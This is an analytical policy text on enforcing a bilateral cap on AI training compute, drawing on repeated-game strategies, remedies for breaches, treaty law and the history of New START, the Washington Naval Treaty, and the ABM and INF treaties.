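Under generous tit-for-tat, a state always answers compliance with compliance but lets some breaches go unanswered. Molander proposed this remedy, and Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund later studied how such strategies spread through a population. The share of breaches a state forgives, g, should be small enough to rule out two kinds of cheating.

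A rival that breaks the cap once and then accepts the response gains T − C, and loses C − S with probability 1 − g. A rival that breaks the cap all the time gets gT + (1 − g)R per period. For a patient government, neither pays if g is no greater than the smaller of

1 − (T − C)/(C − S) and (C − R)/(T − R).

With Gan's payoffs these are 0.63 and 0.68, and the lower value is the limit, so a state can forgive up to 63% of breaches. With the tournament payoffs the limit is one third, which is the rate *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) gives for generous tit-for-tat.

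The next table assumes each side makes an error in 1% of periods. The last column shows a rival's total gain from one deliberate breach if it then complies again.

| Share of breaches forgiven | Average payoff with errors | Rival's gain from one deliberate breach |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.83 | −1.20 |
| 10% | 2.40 | −1.01 |
| 30% | 2.46 | −0.63 |
| 63% | 2.48 | 0 |
| 80% | 2.49 | 0.32 |

Most of the benefit of forgiveness comes from the first 10%. Forgiving 63% instead of 30% adds only 0.02 to the average and removes the whole penalty for a deliberate breach. Designers should therefore stay well below the maximum, especially with a chip-independent rival. If the rival's R is 1.8, the maximum falls to 50%. If its R is 1.8 and its T is 4.0, the maximum is 21%, and once T exceeds 4.4, any forgiveness makes cheating even more attractive.

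Forgiveness also lowers the payoff of the state that grants it. Against a rival that never complies, a state that forgives 63% of breaches averages 0.75, compared with 1.0 if it matches every one. The rival gets 2.39, only slightly less than it would get by complying. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) adds that an apparent error may be a ploy to collect the temptation payoff now and then.

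A state can answer every breach with a slightly smaller one. If each response is 70% as large as the breach it answers, the seventh response after a mistake is about 8% of the mistake's size, so the dispute dies out. A rival that breaches deliberately still faces a substantial response every time. This works better than forgiving breaches at random, which no government would do, or forgiving the first breach each year, which would give the rival one unpunished breach a year.

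### Contrition and win-stay lose-shift

Under contrite tit-for-tat, a state that breaks the cap by mistake accepts one period of punishment without retaliating, and then both comply. This repairs an error faster than random forgiveness and doesn't reward cheating. But both sides must agree who broke the cap first. As Boerlijst and colleagues show, one misreading sets off the same retaliation as under ordinary tit-for-tat, because each side considers its own response justified.

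Wu and Axelrod (1995) found that generosity works very well against players who have not adapted to errors, and contrition works better once they have. Under a cap, contrition is realistic only if inspectors can establish what happened and both governments accept the result.

A state that plays win-stay lose-shift repeats its last move if its rival complied and switches if its rival exceeded the cap. If both states play this way, a mistaken breach leads to one period of racing, and then both return to compliance. A deliberate breach gains nothing if T + R (breaching alone, then racing together) is at most 2C (two periods of mutual compliance). This holds with Gan's payoffs (4.2 against 5.0), only just holds when R rises to 1.8, and fails when T also rises to 4.0. Against a rival that never complies, the strategy returns to the cap every second period and averages 0.8. It also requires a government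 that exceeded the cap by accident to exceed it again on purpose in the next period, which would be hard to explain to the other side.

Under another simple remedy, tit-for-two-tats, a state retaliates only after two breaches in a row. This avoids retaliation for isolated errors, but it also lets a rival break the cap every other period without punishment. The rival's payoff would average 2.85, more than it gets by complying.

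Herrera and Kydd looked for strategies that work even when each side blames the other. In their simulations, the successful ones included tit-for-two-tats and two new strategies that return to cooperation after one or two rounds in which both sides have suffered. None of these requires an apology. Herrera and Kydd compare this with relations between the United States and China after the violence at Tiananmen Square in 1989. The two governments never agreed on who had acted wrongly, but they resumed cooperation after a limited period of mutual punishment. Under a compute cap, then, cooperation should resume without a confession once inspectors have confirmed something they can check, such as a stopped run.

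### Why returning to the cap does not undo a breach

In the textbook repeated game, each round's payoffs depend only on the moves in that round. If a baker breaks an agreement to close on Sundays, she can close the next Sunday and her neighbour loses no further trade. Compute caps differ because a state that trains a forbidden model still has it after returning to the cap.

Copying the rival's last move doesn't restore the balance. Suppose state B trains a model with three times the permitted compute and then returns to compliance. If state A learns of both at the same time, copying B's latest move means continuing to comply, and B keeps its lead. If A trains an equal model, the two are level again, but both have a model the cap should have prevented, and B has had longer to use its own. When two states alternate breaches, each response adds another model, so AI is more advanced than before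 even if the dispute ends.

The leftover model also weakens deterrence. With Gan's payoffs, a state that breaches once under tit-for-tat gains 0.7 and then loses 1.9. If the model still gives it an extra 0.1 per period after the response, the state breaks even after twelve periods of renewed compliance.

Better algorithms gradually reduce such a lead. If a run used m times the permitted compute and algorithms improve by a factor of a each year, a model trained under the cap will equal it after

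ln(m)/ln(a) years.

A training run at three times the cap would lose its advantage over compliant runs in about seven months if algorithms improve sixfold a year, and in twelve months if they improve threefold. A run at a hundred times the cap would keep its advantage for years. Small breaches therefore do less lasting harm, unless the breaching state uses the model to speed up its research or distils it into smaller models that comply with the cap.

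### Repairing the balance

A treaty could require the offender to delete or seal the model it trained in breach of the cap, allow the injured side one training run of the same size, or temporarily lower the offender's cap.

| Repair | What it achieves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the model | Removes the known copies | Nobody can prove that no copy remains |
| Seal the model under joint control | Does the same, and preserves the evidence | The offender could recover it if the agreement collapsed |
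| Allow the injured side an equal run | Restores parity without the offender's help | Leaves two forbidden models instead of one |
| Lower the offender's cap | Lets the injured side catch up below the cap | Depends on a state that has just broken the rules |

Deleting the model under inspection is a useful gesture, but it is a weak guarantee because a copy could be hidden. A model with several hundred billion parameters fits on a portable drive if each takes up one byte. Inspectors are more likely to notice heavy use of a hidden copy than to find the copy itself, since serving a large model to many users takes many chips. Sealing the model is preferable at first because experts from both sides can examine it and its training records before deciding whether to destroy it, though the engineers keep what they learned either way.

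Lowering the offender's cap can make up for that knowledge and for hidden copies. In the example above, barring the offender from new large runs for about seven months would let the other side catch up while staying within its own cap. Under a similar rule in the Kyoto Protocol, a country that exceeded its emissions target had to make up the excess in the next period, plus 30%. Canada, which was far above its target, withdrew from the protocol instead. Such a penalty works only if the offender still wants to remain in the agreement.

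The equal run is the only repair the injured side can carry out alone, so it is the natural fallback if the offender refuses the others. The longer after the breach it takes place, the smaller it should be. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, then six months after a run at three times the cap, a run at about 1.2 times the cap would produce an equal model. A government afraid of advanced AI may not want to do the run at all, so it should be able to choose a longer restriction on the offender instead.

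### Accidents, companies and governments

A forbidden model gives a country the same advantage whether its government ordered the training run or a company miscounted its compute. A treaty can therefore base the remedy on the size of the breach and any further penalty on the government's conduct.

| Cause | Typical evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | Accurate records; the developer stops the run and reports it | Seal the model; no penalty the first time |
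| Company acting alone | The company deceived its own government, which stops the run by the deadline | Seal the model; the government punishes the company |
| State decision | False records, disabled monitors, a secret site or a refusal to stop | Seal the model, lower the cap and allow matching if the state resists |

Motives are hard to prove, and officials who ordered a breach can present it as a company's mistake. A government's response after discovery is easier to observe. If it stops the training run, opens the site and hands over the records, it gives up most of what it could have gained from a deliberate breach.

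Repeated accidents also need a limit. If a government could pass off a quarter of its breaches as accidents and keep the resulting models, it would in effect get 25% forgiveness, which is too much for the rival with T at 4.0 and R at 1.8. Sealing every such model reduces the incentive to do this. A treaty could also treat a second large accident within two years as a state breach, which would push governments to supervise their companies more closely.

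### A run at three times the cap

Suppose the cap is 10²⁶ FLOP and a declared data centre with 100,000 H100s is supposed to run only finished models. Its owner starts a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the speeds assumed earlier, the run passes the cap on day 29 and finishes on day 87. On day 80, the other side notices that the chips are exchanging data in the way training requires. The illustrative deadlines below show how a treaty could move from suspicion to a full response.

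| Step | Evidence needed | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | An unexplained reading from monitors or intelligence | 3 days |
| Challenge inspection | No satisfactory explanation | 7 days |
| Finding | Site records, saved copies of the model and sample computations | 14 days |
| Limited matching | A confirmed excess that the offender refuses to repair, or a refusal to admit inspectors | Until inspectors confirm the repair |
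| Suspension of the cap | A second forbidden run, or no repair within 60 days of the finding | Until inspectors have confirmed 90 days of compliance |
| Withdrawal | Repeated state breaches, or one large enough to threaten a decisive lead | 3 months' notice, with inspections continuing |

The complaining government opens **consultation** by naming the site and the reading that raised the alarm, perhaps through a channel like the one Washington and Beijing have agreed for AI incidents. The other government must immediately preserve all records and explain the activity by day 83. Many alarms should be resolved at this stage, for instance if engineers were testing new network equipment.

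A single alarm is weak evidence of a breach. Suppose a real breach occurs in 1% of months, and the monitors flag 90% of real breaches but also give a false alarm in 5% of innocent months. An alarm then has only a 15% chance of being right. If inspectors confirm 90% of real breaches and wrongly confirm 1% of innocent cases, and their errors are independent of the monitors', a confirmation raises the chance to 94%. After an alarm alone, a state can reasonably ask for its inspectors to be given access, but starting a race would be reckless.

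In a challenge inspection, inspectors have to arrive by day 90, and the host should stop the suspect chips as soon as the other side requests the inspection. In this case the host stalls, and the run finishes on day 87, before the inspectors have to arrive. If the alarm had come on day 35 and the chips had stopped on day 38, the run would have reached only 1.3 times the cap.

A government could abuse such inspections to look for secrets, so the treaty might limit each side to a few a year. Governments might also request too few. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection, but no member did so in the convention's first 25 years. Governments may avoid a procedure that amounts to a public accusation, which is a reason to make short-notice inspections routine.

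By day 104, experts from both sides must establish how much compute the run used, where the model is and who authorised it. A panel with equal numbers from each country could deadlock, in which case the treaty could let the injured side act on its own evidence, but only by matching the breach to a limited extent. The offender would then gain nothing by blocking the panel, and neither side could escape the whole cap by making a false accusation.

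By the end of the procedure, 24 days have passed since the alarm and 104 since the run began. In Gan's model, a follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in about 134 days. Detection took 80 of those days, which leaves little time for legal argument.

**Limited matching.** The dispute ends if the offender seals the model and accepts a lower cap for seven months. If it refuses, the injured side may carry out one training run, no larger than it needs to restore parity. With 100,000 H100s, a full run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would finish around day 191. The injured side should announce the run's size and end date in advance, so that the offender doesn't mistake it for the start of a race. It loses the right to the run if the offender meets both conditions before the run passes the cap.

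Suspension frees the injured side from the limit but leaves the inspections and the treaty in place. Johnson, in *Sealing Pandora's Box*, argues for even more patience with nuclear weapons. The United States, in his view, should keep observing New START's limits after they expire, even if Russia exceeds them, unless Russia gains a significant military advantage. The size of the rival's advantage is a sensible test for a compute cap too, but a government would have to apply it sooner, because a new model can spread through an economy and an army faster than new missiles can be deployed.

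Arms control treaties commonly require three months' notice before a state withdraws, which is slightly longer than the 87-day training run in this example. A government could therefore announce its departure and have a forbidden model ready by the day it left, unless the cap and inspections still bound it during the notice period.

### What treaty law allows

Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, if one party to a bilateral treaty commits a "material breach", the other may suspend or end the treaty, in whole or in part. A material breach is either a rejection of the treaty without a legal ground or a violation of a provision essential to its purpose. A secret training run at three times the cap would almost certainly qualify, but a late report or a 1% miscount probably would not.

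If one party breaches a treaty that has more than two parties, the others can suspend or end it by unanimous agreement. A state specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. Any innocent party can suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position. This last rule fits arms control well, and China could use it if an American ally's breach threatened the balance the cap depends on.

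Under the Convention's default procedure, a state must notify the others in writing and wait at least three months before acting, except in cases of special urgency. The United States has signed the Convention but never ratified it, though it accepts many of its rules as customary law. The delay and the US position are both reasons to write the deadlines and responses into the treaty itself, which Article 60 permits.

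As Johnson explains, New START allowed withdrawal but made no provision for suspension. When Russia suspended its participation in 2023, it relied partly on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which covers a fundamental change of circumstances, and the United States called the suspension illegal. If a compute treaty defined suspension, the two governments would at least not have to argue about whether the treaty allowed it at all.

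Separate rules cover countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that a state takes to make another return to compliance. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out these rules in 2001. The injured state must first call on the offender to comply and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent steps to protect its rights. Its countermeasures must be proportionate to the injury and stop once the offender complies.

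The International Court of Justice applied a proportionality test in 1997 to a dispute over dams on the Danube. Hungary had abandoned its part of a joint project, and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting most of the river's water into a canal on its own territory. The court held that Hungary had broken the treaty, but that the diversion was disproportionate. By the same reasoning, if one state carried out a training run at three times the cap, its rival could justify a similar run more easily than unlimited training.

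Under the general rules, countermeasures should also be reversible as far as possible. A government that matched a breach by training its own model would have trouble meeting this requirement, because training is not reversible. If the treaty itself authorises a matching run of limited size, the run is no longer a breach, and the other side knows in advance what response it will face.

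## What New START and other mutual ceilings show

No two states have tried a reciprocal compute cap, but the United States and Russia limited their nuclear weapons by agreement for more than fifty years. Their last treaty, New START, broke down in stages between 2020 and 2026. At each stage, one side had to decide whether to also stop doing what the other had stopped.

### How New START worked

Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in April 2010, and it took effect on 5 February 2011. It covered strategic weapons, which each country would use to strike the other's homeland: land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) and heavy bombers. Article II, reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *New START Treaty*, set three limits and gave both sides seven years to meet them. The table compares these limits with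 the last figures both governments exchanged, in September 2022.

| What the treaty counted | Limit | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed ICBMs, SLBMs and heavy bombers | 700 | 659 | 540 |
| Warheads on deployed ICBMs and SLBMs, and those counted for deployed bombers | 1,550 | 1,420 | 1,549 |
| Deployed and non-deployed launchers and heavy bombers | 800 | 800 | 759 |

New START monitored spare missiles without limiting their number, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The treaty's limit on launchers (silos, trucks and submarine tubes) made these spares less useful for a breakout, because a missile cannot fly without a launcher. A compute treaty could likewise count spare chips and limit the data centres able to run them.

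New START let each side choose its own mix of weapons and replace old ones with better ones. It counted each bomber as one warhead however many it carried, so the real totals could exceed the limit of 1,550 by a few hundred. The treaty did not limit stored warheads, short-range nuclear weapons or missile defences.

Under New START, the United States and Russia each declared twice a year how many weapons they had. They also notified each other before launching a missile and when they moved one or changed its status. Each side could make 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons, on as little as 32 hours' notice. They shared some of the data their missiles transmitted in test flights and promised not to hide weapons from each other's satellites. A Bilateral Consultative Commission dealt with complaints.

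Satellite images show how many silos there are, but not how many warheads each missile carries, so New START inspectors picked a missile and looked. Suppose they checked one missile at random on each of their ten visits a year. If one missile in ten carried too many warheads, they would have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of finding at least one in a year. If one in a hundred did, the chance would be under 10%. The inspections could therefore expose a large hidden expansion but would probably miss a small one. Both governments could accept this because a few extra warheads would make little difference.

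### Russia's suspension and the American answer

Both sides stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them, although in 2021 they extended the treaty to February 2026. The United States accused Russia of refusing to readmit inspectors and cancelling a commission meeting. Russia replied that Western sanctions kept its own inspectors from getting visas and flights.

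The United States and Russia also disagreed about the count. The United States had modified 56 submarine tubes and 41 B-52 bombers so they could no longer deliver nuclear weapons, and had stopped counting them toward the limit. Russia did not accept the modifications. By Russia's count, repeated in *The New START Treaty* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik International, the United States was 101 over the limit. Each government therefore believed the other had broken the treaty first, and the commission never settled the matter.

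Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START on 21 February 2023, but Russia promised to stay within the treaty's numerical limits. In late March, Isachenkov (2023) reported in *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills* that Moscow had stopped all notifications, including those of missile tests. A day later, Russia said it would still announce launches under a separate 1988 agreement. Johnson describes four countermeasures that the United States had taken by June.

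| What Russia had stopped | What the United States did |
|---|---|
| Declaring its weapons twice a year | Stopped sending its own declarations, but published its totals |
| Reporting the status and location of its weapons | Stopped its own reports, but still announced missile launches |
| Admitting inspectors | Stopped admitting Russian inspectors |
| Sharing data from missile tests | Stopped sharing its own |

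Washington matched each Russian step in kind, went no further, and described its measures as proportionate and reversible. This limited matching worked in that neither government used the dispute as a reason to deploy more warheads.

Losing American data did not bring Russia back to New START. Moscow had already decided that it could do without the data, so the loss was little punishment. Johnson quotes Heather Williams, an arms control specialist in Washington, who thinks Russia was probably trying to make the United States stop supporting Ukraine. Matching a breach gives a state little reason to return if it broke the agreement over something else. A compute cap would face the same danger in a crisis over Taiwan.

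The suspension also shows that the two political systems treat treaties differently. Both chambers of the Russian parliament voted unanimously to extend New START in 2021 and unanimously to suspend it two years later, each time at Putin's request. A Russian law promising restraint would therefore have added little to Putin's own word.

Without inspections, Washington became less certain about Russia's warhead numbers. Johnson cites a report in which the State Department said it could not verify that Russia had stayed within the limit of 1,550 warheads. In January 2025, the department told Congress that Russia might have slightly exceeded the limit during parts of 2024, but that it saw no large-scale breach.

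### Expiry and after

In September 2025, Putin offered to keep New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same, which would have been a reciprocal cap without inspections. President Trump at first spoke well of the idea, but by January he was saying "If it expires, it expires", according to The Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026). On 4 February, the Russian foreign ministry said it had received no formal answer and no longer considered itself bound. The treaty expired the next day.

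China was one reason for the American refusal. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official responsible for arms control, called a treaty with only one nuclear power "simply inappropriate in 2026". China had about 600 warheads and was on course for about 1,000 by 2030. Moscow replied that a wider treaty would have to include Britain and France. A ceiling on two countries can lose its value to one of them as a third country's arsenal grows, even if both comply. A compute cap between Washington and Beijing would face the same problem if another country built up its own AI industry.

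American and Russian negotiators met in the United Arab Emirates that week. They agreed on the need for new talks and restored contacts between their armed forces, according to Africanews' *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026). Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

The United States began to use its new freedom almost at once. Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported on 10 February that the Navy had started putting more missiles on some submarines. If the Navy is using the modified tubes, Russia was right that the United States could reverse the modifications. Коммерсантъ's *США готовы установить дополнительные ядерные боеголовки на ракеты Minuteman III* reported that the Air Force said it was ready, if ordered, to add warheads to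 its 400 Minuteman III missiles, which carry one each, and to make 30 B-52s nuclear-capable again. One extra warhead on every Minuteman would raise the September 2022 total to 1,820, about 17% above the old limit.

Russia and the United States blame each other for the lack of a new agreement. In Sputnik International's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire* (2026), Russia's envoy in Geneva said that Washington wanted to be free to expand its forces. In August, Коммерсантъ's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that the United States had refused to hold talks under current conditions. Trump, Xi and Putin discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November but agreed only to a dialogue on reducing risks. Kang explains in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that China still wants the other two to make deep cuts before it accepts any limit.

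Independent estimates from around the time New START expired do not point to a build-up under the treaty. Fox News cites experts who put each side at roughly 4,000 warheads, about 1,700 of them deployed. The deployed figure is above the treaty's limit of 1,550 mainly because the experts count the bombs and cruise missiles at bomber bases. The Federation of American Scientists, as summarised in topwar.ru's *Ядерный арсенал США, 2026 год* (2026), estimated that the United States had 1,370 warheads on ballistic missiles and 300 at bomber bases in February 2026. Under the treaty's rules, the American total would have been a little over 1,400. The February estimates do not cover anything either side has added since, and Russia's last declared count is from 2022.

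### What kept the numbers down

A large build-up would have been expensive. Johnson cites a US Congressional Budget Office estimate that returning to 6,000 deployed warheads, the limit under the 1991 START treaty, could cost $410 billion to $439 billion, plus $24 billion to $28 billion a year in maintenance. Russia, with a smaller economy and a war to pay for, could afford a build-up even less.

But cost doesn't explain why neither side added a few hundred warheads. The United States had 3,750 warheads in its stockpile and deployed fewer than half of them, and Johnson says it could load more onto existing missiles and bombers fairly quickly. A better explanation is that a few hundred more would have achieved little. The Pentagon concluded in 2012 that Russia could not gain a significant military advantage from any plausible expansion, even by cheating, because American forces could still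 retaliate.

The September 2022 figures don't fit complete indifference to the limits either. Russia was one warhead below its limit, and the United States was exactly at its limit for launchers. Each was well below the limit that constrained the other most. They may have planned their forces to fill their allowances, but it is at least as likely that each would have kept somewhat more without a treaty. How quickly the US Navy began adding missiles supports this, although by then American planners were also thinking about China.

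The threat to match probably mattered most for these small increases. Both governments made their restraint conditional on the other's, and the limits roughly held for nearly six years without inspections. But extra warheads were also expensive and of little value, so New START is weak evidence of what the threat can achieve alone. These other reasons for restraint would be weaker under a compute cap. Governments have to fund a missile build-up themselves, but companies would pay for a compute build-up because they expect to earn money from larger models.

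### The case for not matching

In a 2025 article in a Georgetown University law journal, Johnson argues against tit-for-tat. In Johnson's view, the United States should keep to New START's limits even if Russia exceeded them. It should also leave Russian satellites alone if Russia interfered with American ones, unless the breach was "militarily significant". Whatever Russia did, the United States should publish its totals and announce missile launches and large exercises.

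Johnson bases this on a verification standard that the American negotiator Paul Nitze set out in the 1980s. Nitze thought monitoring was good enough if it revealed a militarily significant breach in time for the other side to respond and deny the cheater any benefit. James Baker, as Secretary of State during the talks on the 1991 START treaty, added that monitoring should also reveal patterns of small violations. Johnson applies the same test when deciding how to respond to a breach. If the breach doesn't make the United States less safe, he sees no reason to pay for an arms race.

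To illustrate his argument, suppose a state gets 2.5 when both sides keep the limits, 2.6 when it alone exceeds them, 2.4 when only its rival does, and 2.0 when both race. If the rival cheats, waiting lowers the injured state's payoff by 0.1 per period, and matching lowers it by 0.5. The rival gains only 0.1 by cheating, so it has little reason to start. Waiting is therefore better than retaliating, and a threat to race would hardly be believable.

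With Gan's payoffs for AI, a state's payoff falls from 2.5 to 0.6 if it waits, but to only 1.0 if it matches its rival. Johnson's conclusion therefore doesn't apply to a large breach of a compute cap, though it does suggest ignoring breaches too small to affect the balance, such as a miscount of a few per cent.

Johnson also hopes that one side's restraint will encourage the other's. In 1963, John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and a treaty banning such tests followed within months. In 1991, Mikhail Gorbachev answered George H. W. Bush's cuts in short-range nuclear weapons with cuts of his own. But Kennedy and Bush were cooperating first, which tit-for-tat also recommends, rather than overlooking a breach. Unilateral restraint has also failed. Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985, but the United States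 kept testing, so he resumed them in February 1987.

Johnson points out that Washington and Moscow observed limits without a binding treaty for more than eight years in total. In most of these cases, though, each side's promise depended on the other's conduct.

| Period | What they observed | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1977–1979 | The expired 1972 limits on missile launchers | Each side would comply if the other did |
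| 1980–1986 | SALT II, a treaty that the US Senate never approved | The same |
| 2009–2010 | The limits of the expired START treaty | A joint political statement |

In the last of these periods, the United States went further and kept sending notifications after Russia had stopped. This is Johnson's clearest example of one-sided restraint, but the restraint lasted only four months, while the two countries were close to agreeing on New START. SALT II supports his argument better. Ronald Reagan abandoned its limits in 1986, citing Soviet violations, and Moscow said it would stay within them for the time being. No sudden build-up followed, and a year later the two countries signed a treaty banning a whole class of missiles.

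### Three other ceilings and how states broke them

States secretly violated the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. The other parties' responses ranged from doing nothing to withdrawing.

| Treaty | Breach | Time until discovery | Response | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval | An Italian cruiser above the weight limit | About five years after it entered service | None | Japan's exit took effect at the end of 1936, and a building race began |
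| ABM | A Soviet radar in a forbidden place | About three years after construction began | Public pressure, and a refusal to sign another treaty | Moscow dismantled the radar |
| INF | A Russian missile with a forbidden range | Up to five years after the first tests | Complaints and sanctions, then withdrawal | Both sides built such missiles |

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 let Britain and the United States keep 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No battleship could weigh more than 35,000 tons. Cruisers could weigh up to 10,000 tons, but the treaty did not limit their number, so the five navies began to compete in cruisers. A limit on the size of single training runs leaves a similar gap, because it does not limit the number of runs.

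The treaty provided for no inspections, and several navies understated the weight of their ships. In 1936, the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* put into the British base at Gibraltar for repairs after an explosion. The British found that it was well over the limit but took no action, because Italy mattered less to them than Germany and Japan, and one overweight cruiser could not change the balance at sea.

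Japan's departure did far more damage than any secret breach. Japanese naval leaders had resented their lower ratio from the start, and Japan demanded equality before leaving at the end of 1936. Britain, France and the United States then signed a new treaty with an "escalator clause", which let them exceed its limits if an outsider did. In 1938, after Japan refused to say how large its new battleships were, they raised the battleship limit from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. The clause is a rare example of a treaty authorising limited matching in advance. But the new limit was too low to match the *Yamato*, a ship of more than 60,000 tons that Japan had secretly begun building. American intelligence underestimated the ship even during the war.

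**The ABM Treaty** limited defences against ballistic missiles because each side feared that the other might strike first if it could then shoot down the weakened retaliation. Large radars take years to build and could guide a nationwide defence, so the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outwards. In 1983, American satellites found such a radar near Krasnoyarsk, hundreds of kilometres inside the Soviet Union and facing across Siberia. Moscow claimed it was for tracking objects in space.

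The Reagan administration publicly accused Moscow of violating the treaty but stayed in it. It could wait because the radar was unfinished and the Soviet Union had no nationwide defence for it to guide. In 1987, Soviet officials let American congressmen visit the site. Washington also said it would not sign a new treaty on strategic weapons until the radar was gone. In 1989, the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar violated the treaty, and Moscow began to dismantle it the following year.

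The United States got the Soviet Union to correct this breach without matching it, by withholding a treaty that Gorbachev wanted. A party to a compute cap could similarly hold back a planned increase in the other side's allowance. Gorbachev's wish for better relations also helped, since his predecessors had denied the violation for years. The ABM Treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States left to build defences against smaller nuclear powers.

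**The INF Treaty** banned ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres, in effect a ceiling of zero. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, and inspections ended ten years later. According to American intelligence, Russia then developed a banned missile, the 9M729, by combining two kinds of test that looked lawful separately. It fired the missile over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and over less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher.

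Russia first tested the missile in 2008. The United States raised the matter with Moscow in 2013 and made it public in 2014. It tried complaints and sanctions for several years while Russia denied the violation and deployed the missile. The United States left the treaty in August 2019 and tested its own ground-launched missile 16 days later. Since then, it has sent intermediate-range missiles to Asia, and Russia has fired a new one at Ukraine. Withdrawal freed the United States to field similar missiles but did not get Russia to give up its own. China was again part of the reason for leaving, because the treaty had never limited its large force of intermediate-range missiles.

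### How far warheads resemble compute

All these responses were slow. Six years passed between the discovery of the Krasnoyarsk radar and the Soviet admission, and eleven between the first 9M729 tests and the American withdrawal. In Gan's model, by contrast, a follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. States could tolerate long delays with nuclear weapons for reasons that mostly don't apply to AI.

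The main reason is that each country could still retaliate after being attacked. Some American and Russian submarines are always at sea, where an enemy cannot reliably find them, and each carries enough warheads to destroy dozens of cities. If Russia raised its deployed warheads from 1,550 to 2,000, it could destroy more targets on land but could not prevent an American response, so the United States would lose little by waiting. A state that falls behind in AI has no equivalent force to guarantee its safety whatever models its rival trains.

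Extra compute also keeps adding capability, though each additional FLOP adds less. By Ho and colleagues' estimates, training with 30% more compute than the cap would add about one month of progress at the frontier's recent pace. Training with three times the cap would add about four months, and with a hundred times the cap about 17 months. A model that speeds up AI research could extend the lead further.

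Missiles are also slower to produce and easier to count than compute. A missile submarine takes most of a decade to build, and satellites can watch the shipyard. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP takes 100,000 H100s about five months, in a building that may already exist. New START's inspectors could tolerate a small error because only widespread cheating would have mattered, but under a compute cap, cheating at a single unmonitored site may be enough to matter.

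Defenders of the comparison reply that much of it concerns procedure. Daley takes the long technical preparation for the nuclear test ban as his model and does not assume that AI has an equivalent of secure retaliation. New START's counting rules, regular declarations, short-notice inspections and standing commission would all be useful under a compute cap. The two governments could also adopt Nitze's standard, which does not require detecting every breach. Judging by Ho and colleagues' figures, a hidden run would gain at most about a month of progress if inspectors could be sure of finding any run more than 30% above the cap.

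The naval and ABM treaties also lasted for years without the conditions that made violations of New START less dangerous. No navy in 1922 had an equivalent of secure retaliation, and an advantage in battleships could decide a war, yet the limits on battleships held for nearly 15 years. The ABM Treaty limited a technology that could have undermined retaliation. Both treaties benefited from slow construction, since a battleship took about three years to build and a large radar took longer. A limit on chips can restore some of that delay for AI training.

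Nuclear weapons may give governments some of the time they would otherwise lack to respond to a violation of a compute cap. A government that discovered a forbidden training run could still retaliate against an attack, so it would not have to respond within days. This protection would last until the rival's AI could find submarines at sea or stop missiles in flight. Treaty designers would therefore want to set the cap well below the amount of training compute that either government expects would produce such an AI, although nobody can yet say what that amount is.
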